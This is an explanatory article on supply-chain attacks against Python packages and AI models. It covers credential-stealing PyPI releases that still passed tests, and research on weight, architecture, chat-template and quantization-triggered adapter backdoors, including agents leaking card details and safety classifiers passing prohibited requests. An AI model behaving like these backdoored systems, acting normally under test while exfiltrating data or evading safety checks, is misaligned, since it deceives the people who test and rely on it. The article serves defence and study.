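People who install the wrong package often find out because their program stops working. An attacker can avoid being discovered this way by keeping all the package's normal functions. Many teams automatically test each new version of a package and reject any that fail, so a malicious version has to pass those tests to reach the team's main systems. Once it is there, a fault would only give someone a reason to examine it. A password stealer can finish its work on one machine in seconds, but it reaches more machines the longer nobody reports a problem.

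The easiest way for a malicious package to keep the genuine package's functions is to reuse its code. The malicious package can list the genuine one as a dependency, so the installer fetches both. It can also wrap the genuine functions, passing each call on to them while changing or recording something. Or the attacker can copy the whole genuine package and add code that no test calls.

In May 2026, an attacker used the copying method on durabletask, Microsoft's Python package for the cloud service Durable Functions. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software supply chains, found 14 added lines that fetched a larger program for stealing secrets. The attacker used a stolen PyPI token, a key that allows uploads, to publish three versions containing these lines under the genuine project's name within 35 minutes. According to SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* (2026), the project file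 matched the previous release's except for the version number, and the package's page still linked to Microsoft's real repository.

### The agent-framework releases of 17 November 2026

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Its package agent-framework is a meta-package, which mainly installs other packages, including agent-framework-core. On 17 November 2026, somebody uploaded two unauthorised versions of the meta-package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, to PyPI. Both still depended on Microsoft's genuine core package, version 1.26.0, so the framework worked as usual while added code stole credentials in the background (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, 2026).

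The upload times below come from *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz. The removal times follow from TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026), which reports that the first version stayed up for 31 minutes and the second for about eight.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 18:25 | Microsoft publishes the genuine version 1.26.0 |
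| 17 November, 20:35 | The attacker publishes 1.26.1 |
| 17 November, about 21:06 | PyPI quarantines 1.26.1 |
| 17 November, 21:08 | The attacker publishes 1.26.2 |
| 17 November, about 21:16 | PyPI removes 1.26.2 |

The malicious code ran through a startup hook. When Python starts, it reads every file ending in `.pth` in its installed-packages folder. These files normally tell Python where else to look for modules, but Python also runs any line in them that begins with "import", as KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) explains. The hook in version 1.26.2 was a single 23-byte line, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*. That line loaded a second file, which contained the stealer.

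The stealer collected passwords and access keys from the machine's settings, credential files and up to 300 other running programs. It also requested new access tokens from Microsoft's Azure cloud. StepSecurity could not confirm that Azure had issued any, and JFrog found that one of the requests was malformed and would have failed.

Suppose a company has a unit test that creates an agent, sends it a fixed message and compares the result with the expected one. The test passes because it calls the genuine core package, which has the same Microsoft code as the previous release, and never calls the added files. But the test runner is written in Python, so starting it also starts the stealer, before the first test begins. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) notes that an automated test could be enough to activate the malware even if nothing imported the package.

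The stealer was also unlikely to disturb the test, because it ignored its own errors and ran in a separate background process where the system allowed this. A test that blocks network connections only inside its own process would not have stopped it. Machines that run automatic tests often hold the keys for publishing software and managing cloud services, so running the tests could expose the victims' credentials. The security company Endor Labs concluded that the attacker wrote the stealer mainly for such machines.

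Version 1.26.2 was harder to spot than 1.26.1. In 1.26.1, the attacker altered the package's initializer, the file that Python runs when a program imports the package. In 1.26.2, the attacker restored Microsoft's original initializer and put the hook and the stealer in new files. A reviewer who checked only the initializer would have found the change in 1.26.1 but missed the new files in 1.26.2.

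The number of victims is uncertain. TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads from the package's average traffic of 6,900 a day. The two versions were available for 39 minutes, which at that rate would give closer to 190 downloads, but some of those would have been of older versions. Read confirmed that the web address receiving the stolen data had captured at most 50 requests. The number of victims could be lower than the number of requests, because one machine could send data every time Python started, or higher, because the address rejected some requests when JFrog checked it.

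Writing for Microsoft, Taylor (2026) advised in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* that anyone who had installed either version should replace every credential the machine could reach and rebuild the machine from a clean image. Going back to 1.26.0 is not enough, because the attacker may already have the credentials. Taylor also warned that copies might remain in companies' internal mirrors, caches and container images after PyPI had removed the originals.

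By early December 2026, nobody had publicly established how the attacker obtained publishing rights. Microsoft found no malicious code in the project's repository. Read found that version 1.26.1 had no tag there and lacked the source archive and the core package with the same version number that come with genuine releases. This suggests that the attacker built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI. A stolen token, as in the durabletask case, would fit this evidence, but Read had not linked the two incidents. The news site The Register suggested that someone had broken into an administrator's GitHub account, but KBY Technologies describes this as unconfirmed.

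Taylor gave no cause in the statement of 25 November. Microsoft reopened the repository on 30 November, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?* (2026). The attacker could still publish after PyPI quarantined the first version, so blocking that release did not end the attacker's access.

### LiteLLM and its container images

The LiteLLM package lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. It has about 23 million downloads a week and often runs on machines that hold keys for several model providers. On 21 October 2026, an attacker used the project's own release pipeline, the automated process that builds and publishes new versions, to release a malicious version 1.107.0. As in the agent-framework case, the malicious code was in Python startup files and ran even if the application never loaded LiteLLM.

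Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* relays the company's account of the attack, in which the attacker used three engineers' GitHub accounts, apparently with stolen access tokens. The attacker used one account to change the pipeline and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete records that investigators could have used. Requiring a second person's approval offers no protection if the attacker controls both accounts.

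The company believes the tokens came from the logs of its internal LiteLLM server, which anyone could reach over the internet. It had seen the coding assistant Claude Code sometimes include a user's GitHub token in text that the server might log. It suspected, but had not confirmed, that the attacker had entered the server through a recently patched flaw.

The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Docker images containing it were available from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC, almost an hour after it was gone from PyPI. Four image tags pointed to the malicious build: v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable. The project routinely moves the last three to newer builds, so even "main-stable" could point to a build that had just been released. A company whose server downloaded "main-stable" between 11:46 and 14:20 would have received the malicious build without changing any of its own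 settings.

The image's build record also listed the wrong source repository, whose name differed from the real one by one hyphen. Users who had stayed on an earlier version were safe, as were customers who used LiteLLM's private registry. In the incidents Wiz observed, the attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after taking them.

In an earlier compromise, in March 2026, attackers put a credential stealer into LiteLLM after stealing credentials in previous attacks, according to Akamai (2026). In August, the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack had exposed nearly 2,500 organisations. These are counts of companies connected with the stolen data, and the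 attackers did not necessarily enter all of their systems.

### Small changes that weaken a model

Instead of stealing passwords, a malicious package can alter how a model behaves. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, a 2025 conference paper by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, studies changes that reduce a model's robustness, its ability to give correct answers when somebody deliberately manipulates the input. The paper assumes that an attacker can contribute code to one of the packages a model depends on, and that the company running the model already watches for suspicious network traffic and unusual requests to the operating system.

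In Python, the packages a program imports share the same memory. A minor dependency can therefore replace a function or setting in a major one, such as PyTorch or its image library TorchVision, for the whole program. The major package's files stay the same on disk, so their hashes still match. Any dependency could contain such code, and machine-learning packages can have many. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Transformers, compared with 14 for requests, a widely used package for fetching web pages.

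In one example, a dependency makes TorchVision shrink images with a weaker method than the safe one the program requested. Image classifiers usually shrink a picture before classifying it. Suppose the program reduces an image from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100. The safe method averages each block of 100 pixels, so every pixel has a small influence. The weaker method, called "nearest neighbour", keeps only one pixel from each block. Someone who controls those pixels can make a picture that looks like one thing to a person but is classified as another. Ordinary photographs look similar either way, so test accuracy would probably change little.

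In another example, a malicious dependency wraps softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. Some services use these probabilities to detect people trying to copy the model, who tend to send many inputs on which the model is nearly undecided. Suppose the real function gives 52% for "cat" and 48% for "dog". The altered one might give 90% and 10%, so the request no longer looks suspicious. The model's accuracy stays the same because its answers don't change. A test that compared the probabilities with stored values would detect the change, but only if it ran with the malicious dependency loaded, so PyTorch's developers would miss it when testing PyTorch alone.

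Gao and colleagues also describe changes that affect language models. A dependency can add instructions to the user's message after the service's filter has checked it. It can also send a separate safety checker a harmless message in place of the real one, so the checker approves the request without receiving the real message.

The examples are proofs of concept. Gao and colleagues did not measure how the changes affected the models' accuracy or robustness, or test whether reviewers or existing test suites would notice them. The softmax example leaves the answers unchanged by design, but the image example's effect on ordinary accuracy is only predicted. It is also unclear how easily an attacker could get such code past the maintainers of a real project.

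They did examine how often developers discuss this kind of risk, using two language models to sort 549,635 issues and proposed code changes from 50 popular machine-learning projects. In PyTorch, 1.40% of issues and proposed changes mentioned any safeguard against supply-chain attacks, and in Keras 0.87% did. Even these mentions often had another purpose. For example, developers recommended fixed package versions mostly to make their results repeatable. The percentages for 50 popular Linux projects were similar. These figures are weak evidence about code review, since a maintainer can inspect a change carefully without writing about supply chains.

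Gao and colleagues argue more convincingly that the attack is hard to detect. A tool that monitors network connections and sensitive operating-system requests would miss it, because replacing a function in memory involves neither. Checking each loaded function against a trusted hash while the program runs is also unreliable, since the dependency can tamper with the check. A separate program could inspect the memory from outside, but they consider this too complicated.

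They recommend analysing the source code of every dependency for attempts to overwrite another package's functions or variables, and having a machine-learning security expert assess any that are found. They expect few false alarms because packages rarely modify each other. However, legitimate code sometimes makes such changes. For example, Alibaba's custom model code replaced the Qwen2 code built into Transformers. A reviewer would still have to judge whether each replacement was harmless.

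### Checking a new release

The most direct check is to compare the new release with the last one known to be good, before installing either. A Python package usually arrives as a wheel, a compressed archive that ordinary tools can open without running its contents. For agent-framework 1.26.1, the comparison would have shown a new startup file, a new module and a dependency still at version 1.26.0. It would also have shown that the usual source archive was missing. For durabletask, the comparison would have had to include the code to find the 14 added lines, because only the version number had changed in the project files.

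Comparing a release with an earlier one works best when the update is small. A large update can have thousands of legitimate changes, and a reviewer may overlook a few malicious lines among them. Compiled code is harder to compare because people cannot read it directly and it can change with every build. The malicious LiteLLM release contained compiled malware and came in seven builds for different systems, so a reviewer would have needed to examine the build that the company installed. The comparison also fails if the earlier release was already malicious, and it misses changes in the package's dependencies unless the reviewer compares those too.

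A quicker check is to search the folder of installed packages for `.pth` files, which run at startup, and read any that are new. The search should not use Python, since starting Python would run the hook. According to KBY Technologies, JFrog found that even uninstalling agent-framework with pip ran the stealer once more. Searching for known file names is not enough, because the names from version 1.26.1 do not appear in 1.26.2.

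Some genuine packages install startup files, so finding one doesn't prove an attack. The list also misses malicious code that runs only when a program imports the package, as in the torchtriton case, or calls a particular function. Python can also run other files at startup, such as `sitecustomize.py`, which a search for `.pth` files would not find.

A team can also install the package on an isolated machine that holds no real credentials, start Python, run the tests and record which files the programs read and which addresses they contact. The agent-framework stealer would have been easy to spot there, because it read credential files and tried to send data to an unrelated website. The team needs to record both failed and successful connections, since the stealer did not report its failures. The stealer in LiteLLM would have been harder to spot, because it sent data to a "healthcheck" address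 on litellm.dev, a domain that could pass for the project's own.

Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends further limits on the real build machines after such a test. He told Help Net Security that companies should install from an internal mirror of approved versions, delete each build environment after use, make credentials expire within an hour and block connections to addresses not on an approved list. These measures reduce what a stealer can take if the earlier checks miss it.

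An isolated test covers only what the package does during the test. Malicious code may stay inactive until a later date or check for a cloud service that the test machine does not have. LiteLLM's malware also had a component that checked a file on GitHub for the location of more code to run. The file was empty when the security company Socket checked it on 21 October. A test that day would have recorded a connection to GitHub, which many build machines have to allow, but no further download. The changes that Gao and colleagues describe would leave even less to find, because they need no network connection and read no private files.

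## Models and adapters that behave normally when tested

The malicious packages in the previous section passed tests because they still ran the genuine code. A substituted model with a backdoor can also pass, because it behaves normally until a particular condition, called the trigger, occurs. The trigger can be a phrase in the user's message, a detail on a web page or the number format in which the user stores the model.

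An attacker can make the change in four places, and each leaves different parts of the model untouched.

| Place of the change | What can stay the same | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | File names, dimensions, code and template | Some or all of the stored numbers | Laboratory demonstrations |
| Structure | The learned weights | The code that determines how the model calculates | Laboratory demonstrations |
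| Chat template | All the weights | The text that the model reads | Laboratory demonstrations and a real attack in November 2026 |
| Adapter | The whole base model | The small set of extra weights | Laboratory demonstrations |

### Weights

Altered weights can load exactly like the originals and still contain a backdoor. *BadNets* (2017) showed this in image classifiers. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) calls that work seminal. *PoisonGPT*, a language model altered to give a false answer about the moon landing, followed in 2023. Researchers created both as demonstrations, and neither involved victims.

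Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on examples of their own work. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning overwrites a backdoor in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools or using websites. The tests started with open Qwen models that already had a backdoor in their weights. If the trigger appeared in something the agent read, the agent sent private information to an outside server.

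The researchers then fine-tuned these models on clean examples only. They tried sets of about 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples for τ-Bench, which tests how well an agent handles customers' requests. For WebArena, which tests the use of websites, they used the same data source that had carried the backdoor, with the malicious examples removed. The agents still leaked information in over 90% of triggered tasks on τ-Bench and in all of them on WebArena. Their task success rates rose at first, so a company that measured only task success would have thought the fine-tuning had worked.

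The backdoor probably survives because clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't discourage the model from responding to it. In another experiment consistent with this explanation, Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored model by trial and error on tasks without the trigger, rewarding it for each task it completed. After three rounds, its success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but it still leaked data 99.6% of the time when the trigger appeared, compared with 99.7% before.

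A leak is also easy to overlook because the agent can send the data and still finish the task. When the researchers instead planted a backdoor that sent the agent to a different website, the backdoor worked in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of them, which a user would probably notice.

The fine-tuning result may overstate how durable a typical backdoor is, because a quarter or a half of the examples used to plant it were malicious. A backdoor planted with fewer malicious examples might fade sooner. The τ-Bench part also had only 25 test tasks. However, the backdoor in the trial-and-error experiment did not fade either, and that model had learned from only 5% malicious examples. At the same 5%, models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked data in about 99.7% of tasks, so the larger models were no safer. A detector based on changes in the weights caught every attack,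 but it also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

### Structure

A model's structure is the code that determines which calculations the model performs and in what order. Someone can edit this code without changing any of the learned weights. A comparison with the original model would then find those weights unchanged, although it might reveal an extra block of numbers that the added code uses.

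In July 2026, Briglia and colleagues demonstrated this with models that handle both images and text. Their added code checks each input for a trigger. If there is none, the code adds zero to the model's internal numbers, leaving the output unchanged. When the trigger is present, it adds a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model towards the answer the attacker wants.

In one test, the added code made models refuse harmless questions about pictures when a trigger was present. Qwen3-VL refused every question and LLaVA-1.5 refused at least 98.7%. Without the trigger, both models were as accurate as the originals. In another test, the trigger made them classify every harmful image as harmless.

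The trigger in these tests was a common English word, so a buyer who tried a few questions might easily have used it. The unchanged accuracy applies only to questions without that word. An attacker could choose a rarer trigger, as the researchers did when they tested image generators.

The triggered behaviour can also reveal the tampering. Code added to an image-search model was meant to return more pictures of women. The share of top results showing women rose from 15% to 65%, but the share of searches that ranked the right picture first fell from 35% to 12%. Users would probably have noticed the decline.

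Briglia and colleagues also tested whether people could find the added code by reading it. They gave 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them doctoral students, a clean and an altered version of the files that define two models. The added code made up 1% to 1.5% of a file. The reviewers spent the first 15 minutes without being told about a possible backdoor, and none raised a security concern. Eight preferred the altered version of one model, and ten preferred the altered version of the other. The researchers then warned them, described how the backdoor would work and gave them five more minutes, during which one reviewer found it in one of the two models.

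The study had only 14 reviewers and five minutes of review time, so it shows little about how a careful audit would turn out. The reviewers had an easier job than a real buyer in one respect, because they already had the right files. A buyer who knows which version is the original can compare the two line by line, as with a new package release.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove this kind of backdoor because the code that checks for the trigger has no trainable parameters. The attack requires the user to run the attacker's code, either by allowing custom code when loading the model or by installing a package that contains it. If the user loads the weights with the standard library's implementation of that architecture, the backdoor never runs.

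Because the reviewers did so poorly, the researchers built a detector that monitors a model's internal values and raises an alert when they change unusually from one layer to the next. For Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and raised false alarms on 2.6% of ordinary ones. For the image-search model, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs, with false alarms on 9.93% of ordinary ones. The detector can respond only when a trigger appears, so it is useful for monitoring a running service but cannot show that a model is safe before installation. Further analysis can help explain an alert, and for Qwen3-VL it correctly identified the trigger word in 499 of the 500 cases.

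### Chat templates

The chat template produces the text that the model reads, so an altered template can add instructions that the user never sees, and the model follows them as it would any others. The weights stay as their maker released them. Editing the template inside a GGUF file changes the file's hash, but users can detect the edit this way only if they have the authentic file's hash to compare.

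In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) altered the templates of 18 open models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the main test, they used the altered template to instruct the model to give plausible but wrong answers whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase. They asked each model 500 factual questions, with and without the phrase, under both the original and the altered template.

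With the original template and no phrase, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. Adding only the phrase, or changing only the template, changed this by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With both the phrase and the altered template, accuracy fell to 14.8%.

The backdoor probably did not cause the small changes. Without the phrase, the altered template gives the model exactly the same text as the original does. The phrase adds a few words to the question, which can affect some answers even with the original template.

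The wrong answers were fluent and would be believable to someone who didn't already know the right ones. When asked who wrote *1984*, Llama-3.1-8B normally named George Orwell, but with the trigger it named Aldous Huxley.

Some models were much more vulnerable than others. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, but Qwen3-4B fell only from 90.0% to 67.6%. Models that were better at following instructions tended to be more vulnerable, though Fogel and colleagues did not show that one caused the other.

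In a second test, the altered template was designed to make the models include a web address of the attacker's choice. They never did so without the trigger, but with it they included a visible address in about 90% of answers and one in an invisible comment in 81%. The researchers repeated their tests with three models on four programs for running models, including llama.cpp and vLLM, and the success rates differed between programs by less than 5% on average.

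An altered template can do more damage when the model can act for the user. Fogel and colleagues ran one inside Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser, and asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop with fake card details. In all four trials, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three other trials, the agent was asked only to research products, and it sent nothing to the server. A company that tested its shopping agent only on product research would have seen no sign of the problem.

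Existing defences for agents mostly look for malicious instructions in outside material, such as messages and web pages, so they miss instructions in the template. On one benchmark, a defence reduced the attack's success rate for one model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

When the researchers uploaded several of the models to Hugging Face, its automatic scans also finished without a warning about the altered templates. The researchers then removed the models. The scans check for known malware, unsafe file formats and similar dangers, but these templates contained only ordinary template instructions. In June 2025, Hugging Face told the researchers that it did not consider this a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they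 download.

Reading the template on a model's page isn't a reliable check. Pillar Security, where two of the researchers work, warns in its article *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that a repository can display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a different one, so users need to check the file itself. There are far fewer templates to review than files, since the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 different templates.

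### The malicious models of November 2026

The five malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, which came from two accounts, also relied on altered templates. The scan took place on 26 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), Düzgün examined 572,184 templates without running them. (A RAT, or remote access trojan, lets an outsider control a computer.) Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the 3.27 million repositories held GGUF files.

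One account, Mir2k, uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November. Their files contained the trojan, but their templates were clean. On 26 November the account replaced both templates with ones that made the models print the command to start the trojan. People who had downloaded the models before then had the trojan on their disks, but their copies did not print the command. The account also had 12 empty repositories named after models that other developers were expected to release.

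Suppose a company had tested one of these models on 25 November and its servers had downloaded the latest version two days later. The model would have behaved well in the test, but the servers would have received a different template.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at coding agents. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template added a false instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. If the agent had permission to run commands without asking, it could do so without any further action from the user. Nobody recovered the script's contents, so its purpose is unknown.

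ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and scanners for unsafe Python files raised no alert on the Mir2k models. The five models had 2,807 downloads when Hugging Face removed them, according to 黃. KIberblick points out that the removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded. The copy on Ollama had another 173 downloads.

Five malicious models is about one for every 45,000 GGUF repositories, but the true number could be higher. A scan that looks for suspicious templates and extra data after the weights would miss a backdoor in the weights themselves, and Fogel and colleagues warn that attackers who expect a template scanner can disguise their changes.

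### Adapters

An adapter does not change the base model, so a user can confirm that every byte of the base model is authentic and still get altered behaviour when running the two together.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrates QHijack-LoRA, a method for making adapters that behave normally with the full-precision base model. When the model is quantized, meaning its weights are rounded, the adapters give the attacker's answer to one chosen kind of input. The small changes caused by rounding trigger this behavior, and the user's message does not have to contain any special phrase.

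A team may test an adapter with the full-precision model and then quantize the model to save memory, for example to NF4, a common 4-bit format. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used an adapter that labelled requests as safe or unsafe so that a service could block the unsafe ones. They measured how often it labelled a targeted kind of prohibited request as safe.

| Adapter | Full precision | After NF4 quantization |
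|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.33% | 7.67% |
| Altered | 7.33% | 70.67% |

Out of 100 such requests, the altered adapter would let about 7 through during the test and 71 in actual use.

The altered adapter scored higher than the original on F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100. It scored 91.24 at full precision and 94.40 after NF4 quantization, while the original scored 88.19 and 90.23, so a buyer who chose by score would have picked the altered one. The F1 test used only inputs outside the targeted kind, so the score stayed high even when the adapter was letting most of the prohibited requests through.

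The researchers also altered an adapter that classifies the sentiment of financial texts and one that chooses which software function to call. Across the three tasks and five quantization methods, the adapters gave the attacker's answer on 47.67% to 100% of targeted inputs. The attack also worked with quantization tools that the researchers had not used to build the adapters. With one common 4-bit GGUF format, the rates were 44.00% for the financial task and 55.20% for function calling. With 8-bit quantization, which usually changes weights less, they were only 12% to 16%.

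In one case the change did show up in the ordinary score. With one quantization method, the altered function-calling adapter's F1 score fell to 84.90, compared with 98.81 for the original. The drop would have given a team reason to investigate, but only if it tested the quantized version, because the altered adapter scored 99.34 at full precision.

### Testing before and after quantization

As a defence, Li and colleagues propose a paired audit. The user runs the adapter on the same questions with the full-precision base model and then with the quantized one, and counts the answers that were right the first time and wrong the second. The user rejects the adapter if these answers exceed a set percentage of the questions in any category. The limit for the safety task was 12.5%, which would allow at most 7 newly wrong answers in a category of 60 questions.

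The researchers ran the audit 100 times for each of the 15 combinations of task and quantization method. In 14 combinations it rejected the altered adapter every time, and in the other it did so 99 times. It wrongly rejected the original adapter in 4% of runs for one combination, 1% for another and none for the rest.

The audit requires questions with verified answers. Li and colleagues used 120 for the safety task, 480 for function calling and 540 for the financial task. The user has to run each question twice and repeat the audit whenever the quantization method or its settings change. The user also needs a computer that can hold the full-precision model, and people often quantize a model because they don't have one.

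The audit can also miss an attack on a narrow subject. Suppose only one in ten of the "unsafe" questions is about that subject. Even if the quantized model gets all of these wrong, the category has only 10% new errors, below the 12.5% limit. The user would need a separate category for each sensitive subject, and therefore many more questions.

The limit for the other two tasks was much looser, at 50%. Li and colleagues report audit results only for the quantization settings they used to build the adapters, where the attack was usually strongest. With another setting, the function-calling attack succeeded on 32.80% of targeted inputs, and that adapter might well have passed an audit with a 50% limit. A stricter limit would catch more attacks but also reject more legitimate adapters, because quantization causes some errors by itself.

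The audit detects only changes caused by quantization. It does not count a backdoor triggered by a phrase if the backdoor works the same way in both runs.

A user who wants to keep a rejected adapter can try to repair it by training it on the quantized base model. With up to 256 trusted examples per task, this reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.93% for the safety task and below 1% for the other two. Fine-tuning had failed to remove the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues tested. It probably worked better here because the trigger was quantization, which was present throughout the repair, whereas the clean examples in the earlier study never contained the trigger.

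### The tested configuration and the one in use

A test covers only the configuration in which it ran. For a language model, that configuration includes the weights and their number format, the code that defines the architecture, the chat template, any adapter and the program that runs the model. Suppose a team tests a laboratory's original model in Transformers, then gives its staff a volunteer's GGUF copy to run in Ollama. Quantization has changed the copy's weights, its chat template may be different, and a different program runs it. The test results may still be a fair guide to the model's general ability, but they are not evidence that the copy has no backdoor.

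Teams should test the exact files and settings they plan to use, keep those files, and repeat the test after any change. They can also limit what might change, for example by following ThreatRoundup's advice to supply a template they have reviewed instead of relying on the one inside a downloaded model.

Testing the configuration in use would have exposed the altered safety adapter if the test had included the targeted requests, because the quantized model was the trigger. Such testing would not reliably expose a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase, since a tester who doesn't know the phrase would have to include it by chance.

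## How much a passed test says about identity

A thousand good answers from a downloaded model are strong evidence that it is the original only if a substitute would probably have given some bad ones. The backdoored models in the laboratory experiments answered ordinary questions about as well as the originals, so they would probably have passed the same test, which makes passing it weak evidence of a model's identity.

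### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a test result if the artifact is genuine, divided by the probability of the same result if it is a substitute. A ratio above 1 favours authenticity, a ratio below 1 favours substitution, and a ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) credits this rule, the law of likelihood, to the philosopher Ian Hacking.

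Suppose 1% of the files delivered under a model's name are substitutes. Out of 10,000 files, 100 are then substitutes and the other 9,900 are genuine.

| Check | Genuine files that pass | Substitutes that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of substitution after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model loads | 9,900 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| The model passes a functional test | 9,801 (99%) | 95 (95%) | 1.04 | 0.96% |
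| The hash matches one from a trusted source | 9,900 | Practically none | Enormous | Almost zero |

All 10,000 files load, so a successful load leaves the chance that a file is a substitute at 1%. The functional test rejects 5 substitutes, but also 99 genuine files, perhaps because of a wrong setting. This leaves 95 substitutes among the 9,896 files that pass, or 0.96%. A failure isn't strong evidence of substitution either, since only 5 of the 104 rejected files, or 4.8%, are substitutes.

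Passing ten independent tests of this quality would lower the chance of substitution to about 0.66%, but real tests are rarely independent. A backdoored copy that keeps the original's general knowledge will pass a history quiz and a geography quiz for the same reason, so passing the second adds little evidence of identity.

The main risk with a hash comparison is that the user compares against the wrong hash. If attackers falsified the trusted hash for one substitute in 10,000, a match would still lower the chance of substitution to about one in a million. But matching a hash copied from the page that offers the substitute provides no evidence, since the attacker can publish the substitute's hash there.

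The 95% is the least certain number in the example. It depends on what kind of substitute the user is worried about, and an attacker who knows the test can keep adjusting the substitute until it passes. Some statisticians and philosophers, called likelihoodists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, would compare two explanations only when the probabilities are completely objective. A hash comparison comes close to this standard, but for most functional tests somebody has to guess how many substitutes would pass.

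### Differences that affect few inputs

Suppose a substitute gives a wrong answer on a fraction f of inputs and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. A randomly chosen input fails to reveal the difference with probability 1 − f, so the substitute passes a test of n independently chosen random inputs with probability (1 − f)^n.

To have a 95% chance of finding the difference, the tester needs (1 − f)^n to be 0.05 or less. For small f, this takes about 3/f tests.

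| Inputs affected | Chance that 1,000 tests all miss the difference | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | About 300,000 |

A thousand tests are therefore a good check for a fault that affects 1% of inputs, but they will almost certainly miss one that affects 1 in 100,000. The formula also assumes that the tester notices every wrong answer. If the tester notices only half of them because the wrong answers are plausible, finding the rarest fault in the table takes about 600,000 tests.

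These figures are somewhat reassuring for accidental faults, because a fault that is rare in testing will also be rare in use if the tests resemble ordinary use. A service that handles 10,000 requests a day would encounter a 1-in-100,000 fault about once every ten days.

This reasoning fails for a backdoor, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears. The trigger can be so rare in ordinary text that no tester would include it by chance, but the attacker can put it in every request they send and needs only one to activate the backdoor. If the trigger occurred in one ordinary input in a trillion, a tester would need about 3 trillion inputs for a 95% chance of finding it, which would take about 95 years at a thousand inputs a second.

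### What benchmark scores can separate

A substitute can also be slightly worse at everything, as a heavily compressed copy might be. Its benchmark score should then be lower, but the difference may be too small to distinguish from random variation.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Meta's Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% at full precision. A copy in FP8, an 8-bit number format, scored 0.33 percentage points lower, at 77.84%.

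The standard formula for comparing two proportions shows how many questions it would take to separate them reliably. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true accuracies. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). For the two measured scores, 0.7817 and 0.7784, the formula gives roughly 247,000 questions per model. MMLU's main test set has about 14,000, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 1.4 percentage points or more if each model answers all of them.

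A compressed copy can also score higher than the original. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the FP8 copy of Llama-3-70B scored 33.21% and the original 29.55%. A buyer who assumed that the original had the higher score would have mistaken the copy for it.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison much more sensitive. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, models tend to find the same questions hard, so a paired comparison removes much of the luck in which questions come up. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. A formula in Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, uses the proportion of such questions, d, and can be rearranged to give the number of questions needed:

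m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) measured this proportion for Llama-3.3-70B, a later version of the same model. The FP8 copy and the original differed in this way on 3.21% of questions. At that rate, detecting a gap of 0.33 points would take about 23,000 paired questions, which is less than a tenth of the unpaired number but still a large test. On the paper's 20,282 questions, the FP8 copy scored 0.20 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

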